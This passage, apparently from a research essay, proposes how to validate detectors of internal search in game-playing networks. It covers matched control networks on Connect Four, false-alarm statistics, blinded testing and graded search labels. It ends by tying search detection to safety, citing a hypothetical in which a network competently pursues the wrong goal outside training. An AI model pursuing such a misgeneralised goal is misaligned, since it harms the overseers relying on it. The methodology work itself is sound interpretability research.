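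Equal data and equal strength are hard to achieve together. At 100,000 games, the direct network was 528 rating points weaker than DiffuSearch, an expected score of about 0.05 per game. Training it on more games would help. Its agreement with Stockfish's moves rose by 14.5 percentage points when the number of games grew tenfold, and at that rate it would need roughly 700,000 games to catch up. Ruoss and colleagues' cloned network, which is only slightly larger, reached 56.7% agreement with a million games. But a control trained on more games than DiffuSearch no longer has equal data. One solution is to build two controls, one with equal data and one with equal strength, and require the detector to distinguish DiffuSearch from each.

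The networks should also agree with each other position by position, because otherwise a detector could still infer the label from their behaviour. Equal ratings do not ensure this, and neither does equal agreement with Stockfish.

### A test plan for one small game

In a solved game, both networks can play perfectly, so they can be matched on both training data and strength. The small Connect Four board would suit a first test. The control follows a program that looks up a stored move for each of the 104,399 positions. The other network follows a program that generates the positions two moves ahead, of which there are at most 16. It then looks up their exact values and compares them by minimax. If both programs break ties the same way, they always choose the same move.

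The developer uses the method of *InterpBench* to train one transformer to follow each program. Both transformers have the same design, start from the same random parameters and train on the same positions for the same number of steps. Both output only a move, so the output format can't be used to tell them apart. It is uncertain whether a transformer can learn so large a table this way. Tic-tac-toe, with 4,520 positions, would be an easier game to start with.

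Before anyone runs the detector, the developer should swap intermediate values to check that each network follows its own program. The developer should also check that the two networks choose the same move in at least 99% of all positions, which allows up to 1,043 disagreements. If a pair fails either check, the developer discards both networks.

The number of pairs depends on how low a false-alarm rate the test should be able to establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of no alarms on n independent controls is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

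p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controls, with no alarms | False-alarm rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If none of twenty controls triggers an alarm, the interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to 13.9%, and a rate that high would be serious. In the earlier example with 20 searching networks among 1,000, it would produce about 136 false alarms alongside 18 correct ones. A reasonable plan is to use 59 pairs for the test and another ten for tuning the detector. One alarm on the 59 controls would give an estimated rate of 1.7%, with an interval extending to 7.8%.

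This calculation holds only if the controls are independent. Fifty-nine copies of one table count as a single control. Each pair should therefore have its own random starting parameters and tie-breaking rule. Even then, the result applies only to controls built this way.

The people who run the detector should see the labels of only the ten tuning pairs, and must fix the detector's threshold before they receive the other 118 networks. Those networks should arrive under random codes and in random order, with no indication of which two belong together. Otherwise the testers could compare the members of a pair and flag whichever scored higher, which an auditor with a single network cannot do. They submit one verdict per network before anyone reveals the labels. The report should also include the share of partners flagged, because a detector that never flags anything would pass on the controls.

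### Certainty against skill

The plan measures the false-alarm rate on a tiny game, but auditors want to know the rate for strong networks in complicated settings. In those settings, a full lookup table is impossible, a shallow network is usually weak, and it is uncertain whether the strongest players built without explicit search also avoid searching internally. A detector could raise no false alarms on all 59 lookup networks and still flag a chess network that doesn't search, because that network has richer chess knowledge.

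Graded labels partly solve this problem, because it is often easier to show that one network searches more than another than to show that a network doesn't search at all. On the small Connect Four board, a series of programs like the seven described earlier could search zero, one, two and three moves ahead, comparing at most 0, 4, 16 and 64 positions. In chess, the labels could be lower or upper bounds on search, such as "looks ahead along at least one line" for Leela, or "too narrow to test all lines of five moves" for a small shallow policy.

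In chess, networks that search more will often be stronger players too, so a series of networks graded by how much they search would need matching for strength. Graded labels also don't give a false-alarm rate until someone chooses how much search counts as a positive. To measure that rate, developers still need the small negatives that are known not to search. They can then use the graded series to test whether the detector still tracks search, rather than skill, in larger games.

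A series built from programs can't settle whether search differs in kind from heuristics, because its builder chose the steps. Ordinarily trained networks that vary in depth, amount of data and number of future steps would be more informative. If their scores fell into two clear groups, and only the high-scoring group could solve tactical motifs withheld from training, this would favour the view of Millidge and p.b. If the scores were spread across the range, and success on withheld motifs rose gradually with them, this would favour Jenner's view.

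To test Demski's concern, networks that are equally strong but search by different amounts should face conditions that did not occur in training, like the spacecraft above a grey pad and a patch of red rock. If the networks that search little pursue the wrong goal as competently as those that search a lot, the amount of search predicts the danger poorly. If only those that search a lot remain competent, a search detector measures something that matters for safety.
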